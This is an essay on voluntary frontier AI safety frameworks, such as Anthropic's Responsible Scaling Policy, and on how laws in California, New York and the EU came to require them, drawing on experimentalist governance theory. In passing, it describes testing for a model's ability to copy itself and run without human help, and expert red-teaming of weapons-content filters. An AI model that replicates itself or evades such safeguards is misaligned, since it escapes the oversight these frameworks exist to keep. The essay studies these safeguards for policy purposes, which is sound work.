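# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as policy experiments and templates for regulation

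## What a developer safety framework contains and how laws came to require one

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains very capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic voluntarily published the first one in September 2023. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that require such a document or something close to it.

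A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. This definition is awkward to write into law because it changes with the technology. Legislators therefore use the developer's revenue and a compute threshold, which is a minimum amount of calculation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). These criteria identify which companies to watch but don't measure how dangerous a model is, so the framework has to address what a particular model can do.

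### The parts of a framework

Developers can predict fairly well that the next model will be better than the last, but not which specific skills it will have. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive compared this to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of having an unplanned and dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. If that is right, a company has to keep testing and decide beforehand what it will do if a test finds a dangerous skill.

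The standard list of parts comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. In 2023 it went by the name ARC Evals and formed part of the Alignment Research Center. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) names five:

- limits, the observations that would show a model to be too dangerous to develop further under present precautions;
- protections, the precautions themselves;
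- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warning signs;
- response, including a readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its word.

Most people now call the limits capability thresholds and the protections safeguards. A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and an evaluation tests whether a model has reached it. Safeguards include filters on what users can get from a model and security against model theft. An if-then commitment takes the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place."

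METR hoped the conditional form would suit both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the worry premature, since development would stop only if the dangerous abilities appeared. METR acknowledged that this approach works only if the tests are accurate. It warned that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early signs of these abilities without constant false alarms.

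### One threshold, from test to consequence

The clearest early example is Anthropic's rule for AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company loosely modelled its levels on biosafety levels, the American precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the day, including Anthropic's own Claude 2. ASL-3 was the next level, and its rule was as follows.

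Anthropic (2023) classified a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what a person could already do with search engines and textbooks. By catastrophe it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It started with biological weapons, ahead of chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (together called CBRN). A model also qualified if the ability appeared only after further work costing less than 1% of the original training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not count in its favour, because someone who stole its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could almost certainly remove the refusals for less than that.

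Anthropic promised to test for these abilities during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had never improved, so it rises with better methods as well as with more computation. Because a model could pass the danger threshold between two tests, Anthropic aimed to have its tests trigger early, at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger begins. If the tests trigger at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6, the worst case is that a test just below 1 finds nothing and the next takes place just below 4. That second test comes out positive while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

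That arithmetic depends on knowing how test results relate to danger, which was a large assumption for biological weapons. The 2023 policy specified what would follow from a positive weapons test but not what counted as one. Anthropic had not yet published its biological tests, and it conceded that experts disagreed about which threats to test for. The policy was far more concrete about the other route into ASL-3, early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. It listed five sample tasks, each of a kind that should take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as passing a task, and passing half the tasks met the threshold.

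If a model triggered a warning in testing and the stronger security for ASL-3 was already in place, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the warning was correct, training would stay paused until the security was ready and the company had defined the next level, ASL-4. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

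The safeguards addressed two dangers, theft and misuse. Against theft, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to get the model's weights and states could get them only at significant expense. It had to meet this standard before training an ASL-3 model. Before the model could be released, even to Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts also had to attack the safeguards, probably for many dozens of hours on each subject, and fail to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would also run automatic detection of misuse and ensure that records of use were kept for at least 30 days.

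The safeguards came into use in May 2025, when Anthropic released a model called Claude Opus 4. By then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had reworded the threshold to mean significantly helping people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a CBRN weapon. If testing could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, the company would act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway. It added classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content. It also added more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Weights are very large files, so this limit gives staff time to notice a theft.

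So the first time Anthropic applied its higher level, it did so because it could not rule the danger out, and it kept the right to remove the protections if later tests proved reassuring. (It has since rewritten the policy; METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026.)

A framework also needs someone to enforce it inside the company. In 2023 Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic could also imagine substantially loosening the restrictions, in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. METR had recommended some flexibility because the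 world might be no safer if cautious companies stopped while reckless ones carried on. It added that a company using such a clause should explicitly tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

### From one policy to sixteen promises

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals posted its general account of such policies, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach when it announced the policy. Both built on looser voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic noted that its ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with those commitments.

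OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own framework before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Among the companies that made safety commitments at the summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found detailed policies only from these two and Anthropic.

At the summit, sixteen companies promised to follow a practice that three American firms had started. The British and South Korean governments announced the promise, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea,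 G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, also committed them to setting thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explaining how they chose those thresholds, and describing how their safeguards would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They would assign people and money to the work and report publicly on their progress, except where disclosure would raise the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

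The commitments let companies choose whether to define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. Governments and other "trusted actors" would have some input into the thresholds, but the commitments created no body to judge whether a framework was good enough and no penalty for failing to write one. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who welcomed the agreement, said in the same British press release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

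The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page added signatories on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, but compliance was partial. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list, includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had published no framework. Those four were still missing from a later copy of METR's list, by which time the chip maker Nvidia had added a framework.

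By December 2025 twelve developers had frameworks, judging by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded that many. Since then the frameworks seem to have grown more in length than in number. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, describes fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all of which already had one.

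### What binds a company and what does not

The Seoul commitments were not legally binding on companies. Knowing who writes each kind of document, and what happens to a company that ignores it, helps explain what changed afterwards.

A company decides whether to have a voluntary framework, writes it, and can amend it with its board's agreement. If it breaks the framework, the main consequence is damage to its reputation, though the law may sometimes apply. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a published safety promise that a company never meant to keep might count as deception. But such a case would punish the company for a false statement rather than for a dangerous model.

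A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It binds every company it covers and usually sets the penalties. Legislatures often leave the details to an agency. In American usage, a regulation is a rule that the agency then writes, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A regulation has the force of law, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded the powers that the statute gave it. In the EU, a Regulation is itself legislation and applies directly in every member state. The EU's AI Act is a Regulation in this sense.

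In agency guidance, officials explain how they read a law or which practices they recommend. A company does not break the law merely by not following the guidance, but many companies follow it because it is a good indication of what an investigator would later think reasonable.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted under the AI Act, is only partly voluntary. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the Act's duties apply to them either way. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet those duties, while companies that refuse to sign have to prove it by other means.

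These kinds can also combine. A legislature may require a company to publish a framework and follow it, but let the company choose its own thresholds. The duty is then part of public law, but the company sets its content, so a company with an undemanding framework could comply without much effort. One of the main disagreements about hardening, the turning of a voluntary practice into a legal duty, is how much of a concern this should be.

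The laws that now call for a framework are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI statute in Illinois, and the EU's AI Act together with its Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. It also found that the frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who in the company has the authority to decide.

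## The argument that voluntary frameworks test rules before they become law

The people who promoted the first safety frameworks already had legislation in mind. On 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, Amodei told governments that responsible scaling policies were "a prototype" for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want lawmakers to copy Anthropic's policy word for word, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly imperfect. He expected Anthropic to learn from carrying it out and other companies to improve on the idea, while governments could build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of each policy.

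METR had published much the same argument five weeks earlier. Any rule that restricts AI models based on test results leaves many details to settle, such as which tests to run, how often to run them and which protections each dangerous ability requires. Developers could try out answers quickly through voluntary policies. METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a policy within months, that outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and that the companies would solve practical problems as they went. Regulators could then start from practices already tested in the field and hire people who had run them.

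Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it at greater length in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He described the work as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that many existing tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. In his example timeline, more organisations would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years, while those that already had them found out which were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. In perhaps two years, policymakers could start basing regulations on commitments that had worked. Until then, they could give companies incentives to write their own commitments, but he thought it was probably too early for a law to prescribe particular ones.

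Advocates also point to aviation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), Wildeford wrote that airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and these practices later became the foundation for federal aviation rules. He saw AI on the same path. Companies write their own policies, then make joint promises with governments, as at Seoul, and the promises that prove workable become industry best practice. If too few companies follow a practice, or it proves inadequate, legislators make it binding and can add to it. Wildeford also described how courts can enforce common practices without new legislation. A court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so ignoring a common safety practice can count against a company.

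### Three claims in one

People use the word "prototype" to make three different claims. Since May 2025, for example, Anthropic has used filters to screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content.

The testbed claim is that a company running safety filters learns things a lawmaker could not have known beforehand, such as how often the filters block harmless requests and what they cost. The template claim is that a lawmaker can borrow the structure of the company's policy, for instance its pairing of a capability threshold with a safeguard. The political claim is that a law requiring filters will meet less resistance if companies already run them, because those companies can't easily call the requirement unworkable.

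A legislature can copy the layout of a policy that nobody has tried. An industry can also welcome a rule because it requires nothing new, and such a rule may do little good.

Advocates usually make these claims together. Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind these policies, made all three in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that company policies would supply information that could "inform or justify" regulation, make serious precautions seem legitimate, and develop the procedures that regulation would need. But a company's experience can justify a rule politically even if the company learned nothing from it that would improve the rule.

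### What the testbed claim assumes

The testbed claim is the most ambitious of the three, and it depends on a chain of premises:

1. Regulators don't know enough to write good rules.
2. Companies gain the missing knowledge by trying rules out on themselves.
3. Outsiders can see what the companies have learned.
4. Regulators use it.
5. The rules can still change when new lessons arrive.

Hardly anyone disputes that regulators lacked knowledge in 2023. Even Akash Wasil, an AI governance researcher and strong critic of the frameworks, complained in *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil 2023) that AI had no counterpart to the protocols that identify unsafe aircraft and power plants. There was no full list of dangerous capabilities, and no reliable tests even for the known ones. But this ignorance matters only for rules that depend on measuring what a model can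 do. Wasil preferred a worldwide cap on the computing power used in AI development, which requires no such measurement. So the testbed argument assumes that regulation should depend on a model's capabilities, and someone who wants a cap has less reason to wait for the results of voluntary testing.

The fullest evidence on whether companies learn by trying is Anthropic's own assessment after two and a half years. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the ASL-3 safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that having to comply with the policy pushed the company to build more accurate filters. Anthropic also found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long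 laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

This is the sort of lesson the testbed was supposed to produce, and a regulator could use it, because a law that depends on the moment a model crosses a line would run into the same problem. But this is Anthropic's account of its own performance, and the policy gave the company a reason to interpret its test results favorably. Declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds would have committed Anthropic to very costly protections or a pause. Karnofsky, who joined the company full time in January 2025 to work on the policy, wrote in *Responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), a personal post about rewriting the policy, that he felt enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He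 didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. Even so, an experiment needs an outside observer when its subject has so much to lose by reporting a bad result.

For the first year, outsiders could observe very little. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) conceded that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any company was following its policy, or what its tests had found. Anthropic has since begun publishing Risk Reports, which it has promised to issue every three to six months. They describe what its models can do and explain why it went ahead with them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports but pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, decides what to black out, and has to bring in an outside reviewer only under narrow conditions.

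In 2024 Anthropic proposed a law that would require companies to publish their policies and risk evaluations and give governments some way to check that the statements were accurate. This partly reverses the order of the argument, because outsiders need legislation to see the results of an experiment that was meant to come before legislation. On this view, a legislature can sensibly pass a disclosure law before it knows which thresholds or safeguards work, because the law is part of how the experiment is run.

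Anthropic says that the principles behind the frameworks helped to inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for those laws. This is good evidence that the frameworks served as templates for regulation, but much weaker evidence that they tested rules first, because a legislator could have copied the duty to write a framework in September 2023, before any company had learned much from having one. California came close to doing something similar with SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety and security protocols but failed in 2024, before any model had triggered Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic’s responsible scaling policy and long-term benefit* lists the bill among the developments that Anthropic's policy probably helped to bring about. Supporting the testbed claim would require an example of a provision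 that legislators wrote differently because of how a test or safeguard had performed.

The laws also came before some of the steps Karnofsky had expected before regulation, including the development of outside auditing. In early 2026, after SB 53 and the RAISE Act had become law, Anthropic was still arguing that broad external review was impractical for lack of established organisations to do it.

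The argument also assumes that rules can change. Companies can change theirs fairly easily. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Even so, Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. He had thought of the original as a first draft and had not expected people to treat it as a set of promises the company could hardly revise. If one company with a sympathetic board takes a year to make a large change, a legislature will probably take longer. That is why Anthropic asked in 2024 for rules flexible enough to follow best practice as it developed.

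Wildeford raised a different difficulty with revising rules. Engineers and lawmakers often learn from disasters. The collapse of the Austin Dam in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. But a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to write the next law. Aviation also had decades to develop its standards. He concluded that governments might have to bring in stronger rules earlier than usual, at the risk of bad trade-offs.

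### A floor or a ceiling

In a February 2026 post assessing the testbed goal, Karnofsky judged that a requirement to have something like a responsible scaling policy made up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed. But he did not think any of it came close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

His explanation was that officials in the policy discussions he had observed cared a great deal about which safety practices were feasible without unduly slowing the industry's progress. This made it much easier, he said, to require what developers were already doing than what nobody yet did. He added that this might not last.

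Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0, which removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause. He is also married to Anthropic's president and disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Anyone can check his description of the laws against their texts, but his conclusion that companies should promise only what they can achieve deserves more caution because it also suits his employer.

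In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that lawmakers would treat voluntary practice as a floor and build on it if the political will to reduce AI risk proved strong. If it proved weak, he thought, voluntary practice might be the best that anyone could get. METR likewise expected outsiders to seek higher standards than companies had imposed on themselves, and in the Carnegie paper Karnofsky wrote that developers should face stricter rules than they would choose. He later recalled that prospects for aggressive regulation were roughly at their peak when companies introduced the first policies in 2023, a few months after prominent scientists first spoke publicly about catastrophic risks.

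His explanation of what happened since describes how a floor becomes a ceiling. If legislators accept a safeguard as feasible only when companies already use it, the law can't rise above current practice. Companies that understand this also have a reason to volunteer less, because whatever they do today may become compulsory tomorrow. (That incentive is an inference, and nothing in these accounts shows a company acting on it.)

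Karnofsky used to think that if companies agreed on what an ambitious safety regime would look like, governments might be more likely to adopt one. He now puts more weight on companies adopting more and more safeguards that don't slow them down, so that the law can require more of them over time. Under this approach, legal requirements can grow only as fast as companies find such safeguards. It offers little help with more burdensome protections, and Anthropic has said that some of those it once planned for its most capable models may be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

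Version 3.0 contains two sets of measures that lawmakers could copy. The first is what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second is a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund note that the old policy started with strict safeguards and allowed Anthropic to relax them if competitors fell short, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. A legislature that copied the recommendations would be treating company practice as a minimum to build on. Karnofsky says legislatures have so far been more inclined to ask what companies already do.

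### Objections and replies

Wasil objected to the whole approach in the autumn of 2023, within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company may keep building more powerful models as long as it runs its tests. He thought governments should decide whether it can continue, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. He also predicted that companies would break their policies under competition. If company A needs two years to make its system controllable and believes company B is two months behind, it will feel pressure to go ahead anyway. METR and Anthropic had both written exceptions for such cases. Besides the cap on computing power, Wasil suggested a licensing agency and an international body modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

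Supporters agreed with much of this. METR edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it made the policies look like a good substitute for regulation, and Christiano wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He differed from Wasil over what would happen without the policies. He believed that they made effective regulation more likely, and that in most of the settings where he had argued for them the realistic alternative was less action. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder. *RSPs are pauses done right* replied more sharply to campaigners for a pause, arguing that they had no coherent policy to offer. That objection doesn't apply to Wasil, who had offered three policies.

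Wasil's prediction about competition has held up fairly well. Anthropic openly withdrew its implied commitment to pause, mainly, it said, because it would fall behind less careful developers if it slowed down alone. Karnofsky responds that a unilateral pause was never a core goal. He hoped that policies would make companies work harder on safeguards and give lawmakers something to build on, and neither required an unbreakable promise.

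The change may itself be a useful result. Karnofsky thought two lessons that regulators might draw from it were mostly true: that companies' promises can't be relied on, and that companies can't keep risks low without regulation. If so, the experiment has shown that a duty to pause is unlikely to survive as a voluntary practice, and lawmakers who want one can't wait for companies to demonstrate it first.

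It is harder to say who was right about what governments would have done if the companies had published no frameworks, because nobody can observe that. States and the EU have passed laws based on frameworks, as Christiano expected, but Anthropic reports that safety has made little progress in Washington, which now prioritizes economic growth and competition.

Another objection is that companies writing a prototype will leave out the parts they dislike, above all the burden of proof. Strict regimes, such as the American one for new medicines, require the producer to show that a product is safe enough before selling it, whereas most if-then commitments let a company proceed unless its tests suggest danger. One reader who replied to Christiano's post called the result regulatory capture, arguing that Anthropic had invented a risk framework instead of using more established methods, and that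 the framework would create a false appearance of safety if governments adopted it.

Company frameworks have put some of the burden of proof on developers. Anthropic, for example, had a rule of applying the ASL-3 safeguards in cases of doubt, although it judged for itself whether any doubt remained. In 2023 Amodei said that models at the next level, ASL-4, would probably need an "affirmative case" for their safety, based on a detailed understanding of what goes on inside them. A later version of the policy promised such a case once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a recommendation that all developers make a strong argument for safety at a redefined, higher threshold, so a lawmaker who looked only at Anthropic's unconditional commitments would no longer find this duty.

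One remedy is for someone other than the company to set the standard. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and proposed that a government or industry body define the risk thresholds. In 2024, Anthropic suggested a milder version, in which regulators would name the dangers each policy must address and leave the details to the company.

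Karnofsky replies that the recommendations in version 3.0 are meant for governments to enact. Like the rules for medicines, they would require developers to argue that the risks were low and to cover certain topics, but would let them choose how to make the argument. He says he would support them if political will surged and officials asked for a rule that would keep the risks low. Until then, his own observation counts against their becoming law, since they include measures that companies do not yet take.

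## Experimentalist governance and the conditions for learning from differing practices

The plan that METR and Karnofsky described depends on people learning from the differences between companies' policies. Legal scholars and political scientists have studied that problem since the 1990s under the name of experimentalist governance. In this theory of regulation, a central body sets broad goals, firms or local bodies choose how to reach them, participants compare results, and the rules change in response.

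### Freedom in exchange for information

Dorf and Sabel (1998) argued in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* that American public life had become too complex and changeable for Congress or an agency to write rules that settled most cases in advance. They proposed letting regulated bodies try the solutions they preferred, in return for information about how those solutions worked. The agency would use that information to set performance standards based on the best practice it found, and would require everyone to meet them. Courts would check that the agency had pooled and shared the results. Dorf and Sabel saw early versions of this approach in fields as different as nuclear safety, community policing and military procurement.

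A company with a voluntary safety framework, by contrast, already has the freedom, so it doesn't need to give any information to get it.

Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin later used the theory to explain how the European Union makes rules. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, described four steps:

1. EU institutions and member states jointly set broad goals and ways of measuring progress towards them.
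2. National ministries or regulators pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. They report regularly on their results, and their peers compare these with the results of others who used different means.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, the measures and the procedures, and bring in new people whose views have turned out to matter.

Sabel and Zeitlin treat these as jobs that have to be done, and who does them matters little in their account. One body can do several of the jobs, or several bodies can share a single job.

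### One cycle in European water policy

The EU adopted its Water Framework Directive in 2000 to replace seven detailed laws from the 1970s. The directive gave member states one broad goal of bringing their waters to "good status" by 2015. Good status covered ecology as well as chemistry, and the directive left open how to measure it.

Each country could then manage its river basins in its own way, so there was a risk that "good" would mean something different in each one. To deal with this, the national officials in charge of water policy and the European Commission agreed in May 2001 to set up a forum, which the directive had not mentioned. Its working groups studied what countries were already doing and wrote guidance on which indicators to use and which values counted as good. The guidance was not binding, and the groups expected to keep updating it.

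However, member states had to send the Commission regular reports, including their management plans and monitoring programmes. The Commission published progress reports with scoreboards, using benchmarks that the forum had developed.

The participants reviewed the forum itself every two years and reorganised it as a result. Expert groups modelled on its working groups helped to prepare further legislation, and some of the guidance, such as that on national reporting, could become binding. A voluntary practice could therefore become law in this case, but only after officials had compared national practices under a law that already required them to report.

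Sabel and Zeitlin published this account eight years before the 2015 deadline. They said they were describing the institutions as their designers intended them, and that the available evidence didn't allow a comprehensive assessment of how effective the institutions were. The water case is good evidence that such a system can revise itself, but much weaker evidence about whether the rivers got cleaner.

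### Two conditions and a threat

Sabel and Zeitlin think experimentalist governance is possible wherever two conditions hold. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policymakers recognise that they don't know how to achieve their goals. In a later handbook chapter, *Experimentalist governance*, they add that people have to discover their precise goals as well as their methods while they work on the problem. The second condition is that no actor can impose its own solution without taking account of the others.

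The first condition fits frontier AI well, but the second fits only loosely. No AI company can dictate rules for the whole industry, but each can set whatever rules it likes for itself without anyone's agreement. European regulators had to reach some agreement to create a common electricity market, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can each release a model without agreeing on a capability threshold.

Even where both conditions hold, comparison may achieve little. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that, without some sanction, participants could ignore their peers' recommendations, take part only as a formality, or adjust their information to look good. Their main remedy is the penalty default, a harsh fallback rule that applies if the parties fail to cooperate.

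Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea of penalty defaults in contract law in 1989. Suppose a mill will stand idle if a replacement part arrives late, and the contract doesn't say who pays for the lost production. If the law makes the seller pay only for losses it could have foreseen, the mill's owner has a reason to mention the risk before signing. Most buyers and sellers might have preferred another rule, but this one encourages disclosure.

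The Florence Electricity Forum shows how the same device works in regulation. From 1998 the European Commission used it twice a year to bring together national regulators, ministries, grid operators, traders and consumer groups. When talks risked stalling, for instance over charges for sending electricity across borders, the Commission threatened to use its powers under competition law. The threat worked because competition law deals with cases one at a time, after the event, and so could not have produced the detailed rules that the market needed. A company or ministry that held out could end up worse off than under a compromise.

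Adrienne Héritier and Burkard Eberlein instead saw this case as cooperation in the "shadow of hierarchy", in which parties bargain because the state will otherwise decide for them. Sabel and Zeitlin reply that the Commission had no workable solution of its own to impose. This disagreement matters little for voluntary AI frameworks, because on both readings the participants faced a worse outcome if they refused to cooperate.

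AI companies may have felt a weak version of this pressure in 2023, when, as Karnofsky recalled, the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. If fear of a clumsy law encouraged them to write frameworks, which is only a guess, the pressure will have eased as those prospects faded. The EU now has something a little closer to a penalty default. According to METR, developers that stay outside an approved code of practice may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the EU's AI Office will know less about how they comply. The penalty is mild, but it gives companies a reason to explain early how they comply.

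### When nobody knows where the danger is

Regulators usually worry that companies will hide information from them. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) examines a harder case, in which neither the regulator nor the company knows what needs to be done. Its example is Norwegian offshore oil and gas, where operators work closely with independent suppliers and their joint work can create hazards that no one foresaw.

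They give the regulator two tasks. The first is to make companies search their own operations for hazards, for example by requiring plans that list the risks, the precautions and the tests that will show whether the precautions work. A developer's safety framework is much like such a plan. Any plan will miss something, so the second task is to get companies to report incidents. Companies should record failures that could have led to a catastrophe, trace the causes, warn others in a similar position and change the next design accordingly.

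Norway did the first task much better than the second. Its Petroleum Safety Authority had an excellent reputation, and there had been no rig disaster in its waters since 1980, when a rig capsized and killed 123 people. The authority monitored operators closely but refused to recommend solutions, so as not to discourage innovation. An incident at the Snorre A platform in November 2004 could have been disastrous. In May 2010 gas rose to the platform during work on a well in the Gullfaks field, and only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe.

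In a 2015 draft, Sabel and colleagues trace both to very similar failures in handling information, within the operating company and between it and its suppliers. The regulator's demands for improvement after 2004 apparently made things worse, because they came without help in meeting them and led to muddled reforms. By the time of the draft, the industry had started to share incident reports, but companies could choose whether to respond, so Sabel and colleagues call the system "voluntary and therefore incomplete". American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report every potentially dangerous event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then alerts all the other operators. Peer reviewers check how those operators respond.

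The draft also explains why voluntary sharing tends to stall. A disaster at one company damages the reputation of all, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But strong companies may not want to reveal their techniques to competitors, and weak ones may not want to reveal their problems to anyone. Both motives for withholding seem at least as likely among AI developers.

### What kind of experiment this is

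The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a stricter idea of a policy experiment. He wanted governments to try new programmes, learn whether they worked, and then keep, copy, change or drop them. The blog Global Dashboard quotes this proposal, along with his advice to aim for "true experiments" with randomly chosen control groups. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as experiments*, also explained why officials tend to avoid honest evaluation. They have often argued publicly for the programmes they run, and the facts that show whether a programme works can also be used to question their efficiency and honesty, so they find "safety under the cloak of ignorance". Karnofsky felt much the same pressure over Anthropic's thresholds.

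No one is going to assign safety frameworks to AI developers at random, and with only about a dozen published frameworks, the comparison would be weak anyway. Another option is for regulators to license models as they license medicines, based on required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, found several reasons to doubt that a simple version of this would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define, the risks may spread from one place to another, and the possible harms involve Knightian uncertainty, meaning that no one can reliably estimate their probability.

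Looser kinds of experiment are still possible. The political scientists Christopher Ansell and Martin Bartenberger distinguish three kinds of experiment. A controlled experiment, like Campbell's, holds other things constant to isolate a cause. A Darwinian experiment encourages many different attempts and keeps the successful ones. A generative experiment repeatedly improves one solution in response to feedback.

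Voluntary frameworks are Darwinian experiments across the industry and generative experiments within a company such as Anthropic, which has kept rewriting its policy. Generative experiments can work without a regulator if the feedback is good, but Darwinian experiments need someone to select among the differing practices. If nobody does this deliberately, the market will do it by default, and customers don't usually choose a chatbot based on its developer's capability thresholds.

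The depth of the lessons also matters. In a 1993 study of British economic policy, the political scientist Peter Hall distinguished three orders of policy change. First-order change adjusts the settings of a policy instrument, such as the level of an interest rate. Second-order change replaces the instrument. Third-order change alters the goals, as when controlling inflation displaced full employment as the main aim of British economic policy. Officials mostly managed the first two themselves, while the third was a political matter contested in elections and the press.

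Anthropic changed a policy setting when it reworded its biological threshold, and came closer to changing the policy instrument when it dropped the implied promise to pause. Trying out safeguards such as filters can inform decisions like these, but it cannot settle how much risk of a catastrophe the public should accept, because that is a question about goals.

### The theory applied to AI, and its critics

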